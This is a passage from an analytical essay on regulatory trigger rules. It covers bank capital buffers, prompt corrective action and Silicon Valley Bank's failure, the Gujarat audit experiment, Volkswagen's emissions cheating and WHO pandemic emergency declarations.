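Following the guide exactly would also have meant a zero buffer in many of those countries. Authorities must calculate the gap, publish it and explain their decision, but they may set the buffer above or below the guide and consider house prices, interest rates or anything else they find relevant. In the terms used earlier, the buffer is a discretionary trigger with a published indicator.

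Officials have used their discretion so freely that the indicator hardly matters. Döme and Sigmund studied buffer decisions in the European Union, Norway and Iceland from late 2014 to 2023. Neither the Basel guide nor the extra variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends explained the rates that authorities chose. How a country funds its banking supervision and whether it had decided to keep a buffer in normal times did explain them. Because the gap has had so little influence on buffer rates, nobody has had much reason to game it. It may be hard to game, but we don't yet know whether it would become unreliable once policy depended on it, as Goodhart's monetary targets did.

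Döme and Sigmund also estimate what the formula would have done if European regulators had followed it before 2008. Banks would have held roughly €289 billion more capital in 2006, compared with the roughly €240 billion that EU governments spent on supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017. The comparison is encouraging but slightly generous to the rule, because the total doesn't show whether the extra capital would have been in the banks that needed it. A less encouraging estimate comes from the Bank of England, which calculates that the buffer would have had to be between 3.5 and 5 percent in 2007 for British banks to absorb their losses without severely restricting loans. The guide's maximum is 2.5 percent, so the trigger would have worked but the response would have been too small, as at Lake Mead.

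### Inaction bias

Officials have little incentive to raise the buffer. They have to tell banks, in the middle of a boom, to hold on to profits the banks would like to pay out, because of a statistic whose trend is open to dispute. If the measure succeeds, there may be no crisis to show that it was needed. These conditions favour inaction bias, which Schammo (2019), in *Inaction in Macro-prudential Supervision*, calls a "supposed tendency". The qualifier is fair, because an unused buffer isn't proof of bias. Döme and Sigmund note that between 2015 and 2019 many European countries had negative gaps and that other indicators showed no excess credit either. Leaving the buffer at zero may have been the right response to the evidence.

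The best evidence of bias comes from comparing institutions. *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022) covers 58 countries, many of which had committees to monitor risks to the whole financial system. Countries whose committees had their own powers and voting procedures were more likely to raise the buffer. They were more likely still to do so if the committee or the finance ministry could set the buffer directly. Most countries had no strong committee. If officials were responding only to risk, the structure of the committee shouldn't matter this much. But countries that worry more about banks may also build stronger committees, and a comparison across countries can't fully rule that out.

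The United States is the most prominent country that has never used the buffer. The Federal Reserve finalised its framework in 2016 but has not raised the rate since, according to American Banker's *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work*. It therefore had nothing to release in March 2020. That December it voted to keep the rate at zero, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps big banks’ capital buffer (CCyB) requirement at 0%* (2020). The requirements in the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (June 2026) still include no countercyclical buffer. JPMorgan Chase's 11.5 percent requirement, for example, consists of the 4.5 percent minimum, a 2.5 percent buffer that depends on stress tests and a 4.5 percent surcharge for its importance to the world financial system.

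The stress tests serve part of the same purpose, since they estimate each year how much capital a large bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. But regulators designed the buffer based on these estimates to fit the individual bank, not to rise with a national credit boom, and the Federal Reserve has frozen it at its 2025 level until 2027 while it revises the models. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the capital rules American regulators proposed in March 2026 would apply the countercyclical buffer to every bank in their top two categories. The buffer requires no extra capital while its rate is zero.

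### Releasing the buffer in March 2020

The pandemic was the first big test of releasing the buffer, in a crisis that credit did not cause. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its rate from 1 percent to zero, after telling banks it would raise the rate to 2 percent by December. Sweden went from 2.5 percent to zero the same month, and the Czech Republic lowered its rate in steps to 0.5 percent by June. Most countries with a buffer released all of it, and only six kept some.

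Miettinen and Nier review studies from Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and the euro area, and conclude that the releases worked as intended. Banks with little spare capital lent more than they otherwise would have. Where there was no release, banks short of capital were more likely to make the shock worse. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and supporting incomes at the time, so it is hard to say how much the buffers contributed.

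Banks could have used their other buffers, which exist to absorb losses, but they are reluctant to fall below any regulatory requirement because investors may take it as a sign of weakness and supervisors may react badly. An official announcement that lowers the requirement for all banks removes this stigma. That seems to be the main advantage of a buffer that regulators can switch off over a permanent requirement of the same size.

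### Switching the default

If releasing the buffer is useful but waiting for a signal to build it up fails, regulators can require banks to hold it without waiting for the signal. The Bank of England adopted this approach early, deciding in 2016 that the buffer should be 1 percent when risks were neither high nor low. It later raised this normal rate to 2 percent. The Basel Committee endorsed the idea in 2022 as a voluntary option called a positive neutral rate.

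When the Basel Committee published *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* in 2024, at least 17 jurisdictions had a positive neutral rate or were introducing one, at levels from 0.5 to 2 percent. Australia and Hong Kong chose 1 percent, and the Netherlands and Sweden chose 2 percent. In 2026, South Africa was due to reach 1 percent in January, Poland 2 percent in September, and Spain 1 percent and Greece 0.5 percent in October. Some jurisdictions had to change their laws first. Hong Kong amended its rules in 2023 so that excessive credit growth was no longer a precondition for raising the buffer.

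Under the original rule, banks need no extra capital until someone observes too much credit, and an official who wants to act bears the burden of proof. Under a positive neutral rate, banks hold the extra capital unless someone observes a crisis, so the protection stays in place if officials do nothing. Miettinen and Nier add that a standing buffer covers shocks that no credit statistic would have predicted, which matters most in emerging economies, where crises have followed credit booms less closely. They suggest that authorities without the data or staff to adjust the rate use one fixed level in normal times and zero under stress.

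Banks bear the cost of this buffer even in normal times. Miettinen and Nier think the cost is low if regulators phase the buffer in slowly, because profitable banks can build it out of earnings instead of cutting loans. Regulators have also reduced the cost by lowering other requirements. The Dutch central bank cut a 3 percent buffer on its three largest banks during the pandemic and promised a 2 percent neutral rate in its place. The Bank of England offset its increase to 2 percent with cuts to other requirements. These offsets leave banks no safer in normal times, but let them use a larger share of their capital in a crisis.

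Officials must still decide when to release the buffer, and the indicators are weakest for that decision. They may lower a buffer more readily than they raise it, because a cut pleases both banks and borrowers. In October 2024 Hong Kong halved its rate to 0.5 percent, below its neutral level, to give banks more room to support the economy. Under the Basel guidance of 2010, the buffer was not a tool for managing economic cycles.

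## Intervention in weak banks when reported capital falls

Prompt corrective action is an American rule that is older than the countercyclical buffer. Unlike the buffer, it applies to one weak bank at a time, and it binds the supervisor as well as the bank. As a bank's capital falls, its federal regulator must take increasingly harsh steps, and must normally close the bank when almost no capital is left.

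Congress passed the rule in December 1991, after hundreds of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, had failed and critics had blamed regulators for letting them stay open too long. Delay was expensive because the owners of a bank with hardly any capital have little left to lose. They can take large risks, keep any gains and leave the losses to the government's deposit insurance fund, which repays insured customers when a bank fails.

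Congress also had evidence that regulators were too lenient with ordinary banks. Its audit office, the GAO, sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet the capital minimums. The GAO reported in *Bank Supervision* (1991) that in about half of them, the regulators' work neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. The GAO judged that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would force them to.

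### Five categories

The law sorts banks into five categories. The ratios below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), which covers national banks. The first three columns show capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Common equity tier 1 is mostly shareholders' money, tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as loan-loss reserves. The leverage ratio is tier 1 capital divided by unweighted assets.

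| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
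| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

One low ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. A bank with 11 percent total capital but a leverage ratio of 3.8 percent is undercapitalised.

Under the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*, an undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally can't increase its assets, open branches or buy other companies. If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, it needs permission to pay bonuses to senior executives, and the regulator must take at least one further step from a list, such as making it sell shares, merge or dismiss directors.

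When a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver to take it over. The regulator can do something else only if it documents its reasons and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That exception expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that starts 270 days after it reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless, among other conditions, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that the bank is viable.

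The rule leaves regulators room for judgment but makes delaying more work than acting, which is a sensible way to counter their bias toward inaction. The indicator is weaker than the response it triggers because each bank calculates its own capital ratios and reports them only once a quarter, although examiners can correct them.

### The test of 2008

Like the Lake Mead rule, prompt corrective action had an easy first fifteen years, before the financial crisis. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) covers 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had merged or shut down at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered.

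Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into the bottom three categories. The trigger therefore fired before 270 of the 295 failures, or 92 percent, which is a very good record, but it fired too late. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, and 40 percent of the 270 skipped the first of the three bottom categories and entered at a worse one.

All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that the trigger missed. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More than 300 failures from 2007 on cost the fund almost $60 billion. The fund's balance fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit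 of $20.8 billion at the end of 2009.

The rule may have helped despite these figures, because nobody knows how long regulators would have waited without it. FDIC officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. A comparison of failed banks can't detect this benefit. The officials also said that the 90-day period gives possible buyers time to inspect a failing bank, so they bid more for it. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that GAO had studied years in which weak banks could hardly raise capital. GAO replied, reasonably, that the real test of such a rule is how it works when many banks are failing.

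### Why capital moves late

Capital is a lagging indicator because it falls only when a bank records a loss, after the borrower has missed payments and the bank has classed the loan as nonperforming. In 2006, well before most of the failures, bad loans were already rising faster at the banks that later failed than at healthy banks. In GAO's statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in nonperforming loans raised the chance of failure over the next year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. The model combined nonperforming loans with earnings, funding and other measures, most of which came from research on earlier bank failures. For early 2008, it estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for the banks that the trigger would miss, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

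Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median bank had been on it for 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. The law forced regulators to act only once capital was low, and until then many of them waited, as they had before 1991.

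Congress originally planned for earlier triggers. The 1991 law also required regulators to set numerical standards for banks' asset quality and earnings. In 1994 Congress dropped the requirement that these standards be numerical and gave regulators considerable flexibility over enforcement. GAO later found that regulators made little use of these powers.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those customers deposited money from investors, and the bank put much of it into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. The bonds had almost no risk of default, but a bond that pays a low fixed rate loses market value when interest rates rise, and in 2022 rates rose from 0.25 to 4.5 percent.

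Little of this affected the bank's capital ratio. A bank that intends to hold a bond until it matures can record it at cost, whatever the market price. Bonds it might sell are recorded at market value, but regulators let most banks exclude the resulting gains and losses from their capital, and Silicon Valley Bank chose to do so. Its parent reported a common equity ratio of 12.1 percent at the end of 2022, against an average of about 10 percent for large banks. The Federal Reserve calculated that including the losses on the bonds it might sell would have reduced the ratio to 10.4 percent. That is still far above the 6.5 percent needed to be well capitalised, as the Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) also notes.

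The big losses were on the bonds the bank intended to keep. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts them at $15.2 billion, while the bank's entire equity was $15.5 billion. Subtracting the losses would have left $0.3 billion, or around $4 billion with the same tax relief that the Federal Reserve assumed for the other bonds. Even the higher figure is only about 2 percent of the bank's $209 billion in assets, roughly the level at which the 1991 law calls for closure.

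On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected another $100 billion of withdrawals on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning. The FDIC later estimated the cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund at $16.1 billion. Prompt corrective action never took effect. Because its deadlines are 45 and 90 days, it would have had to start months earlier to help against a two-day run.

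Such a warning was available. The bank listed the market value of these bonds in its quarterly reports to regulators, as Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Senate (Kupiec (2023)). The inspector general found that the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had identified it as one of the banks with the highest losses of this kind. But no rule required a specific response when those losses reached a given size, and supervisors scheduled a detailed review of the bank's interest-rate risk for May 2023.

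The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it, and they noted that they had little time and the benefit of hindsight. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and supervisors did not downgrade its ratings until August 2022, the first downgrade since at least 2017. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve blames, among other things, a culture of consensus in which supervisors kept collecting evidence.

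The law did let regulators act on something other than capital. If a regulator finds a bank's condition or practices unsafe, it can, after a hearing, treat the bank as if it were one capital category lower. But this would have moved Silicon Valley Bank only from well capitalised to adequately capitalised, which brings few restrictions beyond limits on deposits obtained through brokers.

### Banks' own numbers

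Silicon Valley Bank also had internal thresholds for interest-rate risk, which it had breached on and off since 2017. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's review, management responded to the breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk but not the bank's actual exposure. There is evidence that other banks similarly game the numbers that determine their required capital.

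Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). From 2007, international rules let banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and those estimates helped determine how much capital each loan required. Banks switched over one loan portfolio at a time, so the same bank could have some loans under its own model and others under a standard formula. Default rates on the model-based loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. These loans also defaulted more often than loans under the standard formula, even though they required less capital. The banks charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew they were riskier.

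An optimistic risk model can raise a bank's capital ratio without adding capital. A bank with capital of 8 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a ratio of 8 percent, but if its model lowers the risk-weighted assets to 80, the ratio rises to 10 percent. The American rule partly guards against this, because the leverage ratio ignores risk weights and the largest banks must also calculate their risk-weighted assets with the standard formula.

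*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, examines how banks estimate their trading losses. Each day, banks estimate a loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and a lower estimate means a lower capital requirement. If banks estimated honestly, losses above the estimate should be about equally common whether or not a bank was short of capital. The paper finds that when a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more of these losses in the following quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. Market turmoil could both reduce a bank's capital and cause unexpected losses, but the paper finds further support for under-reporting by using a step in the international rules that abruptly changes how much a bank gains from it. Regulators raise the capital requirement of a bank with too many such losses,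 but only after the losses have happened. This is a serious problem for a trigger based on reported capital, because the indicator becomes least reliable as the bank nears the threshold.

### What else could set it off

Most of the 29 specialists GAO surveyed wanted to keep the rule but change it. The main options were to raise the ratios, to set them according to each bank's risks, or to add a trigger that did not depend on capital, most popularly one based on bad loans. Kupiec's *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016) likewise recommends a ratio based on nonperforming assets, partly because depositors could follow it themselves. The FDIC thought that triggers other than capital carried a greater risk of unintended consequences and needed more study. GAO found the basis for this view unclear, but regulators had tried in the 1990s to add a measure of concentrated lending to the capital rules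 and failed to find a reliable one.

Silicon Valley Bank is a better reason for caution. Its losses came from bonds rather than bad loans. GAO's model treated large securities holdings as a sign of safety because a bank can normally sell securities quickly, and more than half of Silicon Valley Bank's assets were securities. A new trigger based on the failures of 2008 might well have made the bank look stronger.

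Another option is to base the trigger on market prices, which banks can't compute themselves. Charles Plosser, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued for market-based mechanisms in a 2010 commentary, *Prompt Corrective Action*, because he thought supervisors fall behind as finance changes and discretion alone won't prevent crises. Market signals about Silicon Valley Bank were mixed. Its parent's share price fell for more than a year from November 2021, and short sellers, who bet on a fall, became more active from April 2022. But the shares were fairly stable just before the final announcement, the credit ratings had not moved, and on 1 March 2023 only one of 24 analysts recommended selling, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. A share-price trigger could also have a magnet effect, in which investors who expect the regulator to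 step in sell first and push the price towards the trigger. Many small banks have no actively traded shares, and the median bank that failed after going through the process in GAO's study had only $263 million in assets.

Supervisors' ratings draw on more information than reported capital, but they can lag too. GAO found that 65 percent of failed banks had skipped a rating of 3, the first that signals concern, typically dropping from a satisfactory 2 to a 4 in one quarter. Silicon Valley Bank's rating for interest-rate risk was still satisfactory when it failed.

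The most direct remedy is to subtract unrealized losses on bonds from reported capital. In 2023 regulators proposed requiring this of all banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but only for bonds they might sell. This would not have changed Silicon Valley Bank's capital category, but counting losses on the bonds it intended to keep would have. The objection is that a bank that keeps its bonds until they mature gets its money back, so its capital ratio would swing with interest rates for no good reason. This holds only if depositors stay, because a bank that loses deposits may have to sell the bonds early. The case for counting the losses is therefore strongest at banks whose deposits are mostly uninsured.

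Regulators had not adopted the 2023 proposal when they issued new capital proposals in March 2026. The main recent change to prompt corrective action loosened the rules. Until an amendment in December 2025, banks belonging to the largest American groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 6 percent to be well capitalised. This ratio also counts some off-balance-sheet commitments. In June 2026 every threshold that required regulators to act was still a capital ratio.

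## Pollution limits and who pays the person who measures

Banks calculate their own capital ratios, and the figures are least reliable when a bank is short of capital. One remedy is to have an outsider measure the indicator. Many pollution rules do this but let the polluter choose and pay the outsider. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, how that arrangement compared with an alternative.

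A pollution limit works much like a trigger rule. The indicator is the concentration of a pollutant in a plant's smoke or wastewater, and the threshold is the legal limit. The response is a penalty, which in Gujarat ranges from a warning letter to an order cutting off the plant's electricity. The trigger is discretionary because the Gujarat Pollution Control Board decides how to respond to each violation.

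### The ordinary audit

Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study hired a certified private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent its report to the plant and the board. The safeguards look strict on paper. No firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, the board can ban auditors who file false reports, and a plant that files no audit can lose its water and electricity.

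An auditor who reported a high reading exposed the plant that hired them to penalties, and the plant could hire someone else the next year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. The board gave the reports only a cursory review, and industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them.

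### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran through the 2009 and 2010 audits and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees so that it covered the real cost of the work.
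- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and at the same spots, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

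Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from their boilers. About 73 percent of the readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range and 59 percent exceeded the limit, so plants were not cleaning up just enough to pass, and officials had not set the limit at a level most plants could already meet. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were inventing figures. A figure just under the limit would pass without attracting attention.

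| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the drop did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

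About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and almost all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were real.

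Yet the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The board's enforcement explains this. When a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off power in under 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Plants seem to have responded to the level at which expensive penalties became likely, which was far above the legal limit.

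The reform did not get more plants to file audits. In both groups, roughly three in ten plants filed none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the ordinary system these included some of the worst polluters. A trigger based on filed reports will miss plants that don't file.

### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fee, the re-checks and the bonus for accuracy. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The bonus started a year later than the rest, and reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as it took effect. This is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but other things might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary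 plants after a surprise re-check there.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee and still invent the numbers, or pass some of the fee back to the client. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win clients even with occasional re-checks. This reasoning is convincing, but it comes from theory rather than from the experiment.

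### Volkswagen's test mode

American car makers run many of their own emissions tests. To sell a new model, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application includes results from a published federal test. In that test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed sequence of speeds.

From 2007 car makers had to meet a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases in diesel exhaust. In a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors had realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that met the limit and appealed to enough American buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the sequence of speeds used in the official test. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test, so the car passed, but cut them back on the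 road, where the car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount.

The cheating made the cars easier to sell. In the company's larger engines, cleaning the exhaust properly would have used more urea solution. The cars would have needed more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have taken up luggage space.

In 2012 some cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that they were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars would start in road mode, and made it also check for steering wheel movement, since nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen also added the feature to cars it had already sold, through a software update it presented to regulators and customers as an improvement.

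### Measuring on the road

The people who uncovered the problem were trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. Measurements in Europe had already found that diesels emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use diesels sold in the United States to convince European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the test team. The project award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

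*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how a West Virginia University team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them in Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The two dirtiest cars, both Volkswagens, also took the official test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. They passed, emitting about half the limit or less. Cold starts can't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the engines were already warm in those tests. Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions.

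Volkswagen confessed almost sixteen months after their report. In the meantime, the Californian regulator and the EPA asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests, while Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults. Then the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told the Californian regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers. The company admitted using the device two weeks later.

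Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and in 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The software was reportedly in 11 million cars worldwide (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

### How a reading fails

In these cases readings were unreliable because the measurer depended on the party it measured, because that party could recognise the test, or because nobody repeated the measurement. Gujarat's ordinary audits had all three problems, since the plant paid the auditor, knew when the visit would take place and had little reason to fear a second check.

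Making the measurer independent does not guarantee accurate results. The Californian laboratory belonged to a regulator with no interest in selling cars, yet it got passing results from the two cars that failed on the road. After the Gujarat reform, plants still knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls or reduce the boiler's load for the day. It is still worth making measurers independent, including where researchers declare the risks of their own experiments and where AI developers commission outside reviews.

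A re-check is useful only if it changes something that the cheating relied on. A Volkswagen put through the same speed sequence again would have passed every time. In Gujarat, the re-checkers used the same methods at the same spots as the auditors, but they worked for someone else and came unannounced. They didn't have to come often. If each audit has a 20 percent chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one of ten falsified audits is re-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent.

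A single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a re-check is weak evidence of misreporting, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day. The accuracy bonus therefore used an average over several pollutants. Duflo and colleagues followed the system for only two years, and they warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### New tests and old limits

On 25 September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices, the legal term for this kind of cheating. As of 2017, the United States still had no standard for emissions from cars on the road, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

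The European Union went further and added on-road tests to its approval of new cars from 2017. Traffic and hills vary, so software has no fixed speed sequence to recognise. A European Commission working group was already preparing on-road tests in 2014 (ICCT, 2014), so the scandal wasn't the only cause of this change.

The ICCT has since reviewed government tests of European diesels made before the change. It reported suspiciously high emissions in 85 percent of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77 percent of tests on early cars built to the next standard, Euro 6. The ICCT chose the cut-off for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading does not prove that a car has a defeat device.

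How hard that is to prove depends on how the law defines a defeat device. The American definition, set out in ICCT (2016), covers any device that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. A regulator doesn't have to show that the device recognises the test. In England, the High Court took a narrower view in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), in which about 1.6 million people had brought claims against several car makers. The trial looked at sample cars made between 2012 and 2017, and both sides agreed that these cars didn't have to meet the limits outside the official test. The judge ruled that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be there to make the controls work better during it.

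On that reading, most of the claims failed, although the judge found against particular devices in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. A broader definition would have covered devices in cars from every lead manufacturer in the trial. The claimants' lawyers say the ruling departs significantly from EU case law, according to Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in ‘behemoth’ diesel emissions litigation*. Even if no manufacturer cheats, a limit that applies only in a laboratory permits a lot of pollution on the road.

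India has adopted part of the Gujarat reform. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that assign registered auditors to projects at random. However, another clause lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company being audited. A designated agency will monitor the auditors, but the monitoring clause sets no rate for re-checks. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of authority. The rules leave the audit fee and how it is paid to government guidelines. If those guidelines let companies pay their auditors directly, the companies could still pay extra for a clean report.

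## Declaring a pandemic emergency and paying out pandemic bonds

From 2017 to 2020, two international triggers covered disease outbreaks that spread between countries. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, could declare an emergency if he judged that an outbreak met a written definition. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, had sold bonds that released money when deaths and other counts reached fixed values. Both triggers relied on figures that governments supplied about outbreaks in their own countries.

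### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's trigger comes from the International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and created the category "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease across borders and may need a coordinated international response.

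The process normally starts with the government of the affected country, which assesses whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of other countries restricting travel or trade. If the event meets at least two of these four criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, one case is enough. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

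The Director-General of WHO consults the affected country's government and asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice. At least one committee member should be an expert nominated by that country. The Director-General makes the final decision, so neither the government nor the committee can veto a declaration.

None of these steps involves a number, so the trigger is about as discretionary as one can be. A declaration leads to a light response of "temporary recommendations", such as screening travellers, which no country has to follow and which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. It doesn't release any money by itself. Ending the emergency also requires a judgement that the event no longer meets the definition.

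### Slow declarations

| Outbreak | WHO announced or learned of it | Committee first met | Emergency declared | Days taken | Reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | About 2,500 cases, over 1,600 deaths |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 cases, 170 deaths |

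WHO itself was mostly responsible for the delay in West Africa. Internal emails that became public in 2015 showed that in June 2014 senior officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. Critics had also recently accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out milder than feared. The Ebola epidemic went on to kill more than 11,000 people. An outside panel that reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 found the delay unjustifiable and recommended an intermediate level of alert that WHO could use before an outbreak met the full definition.

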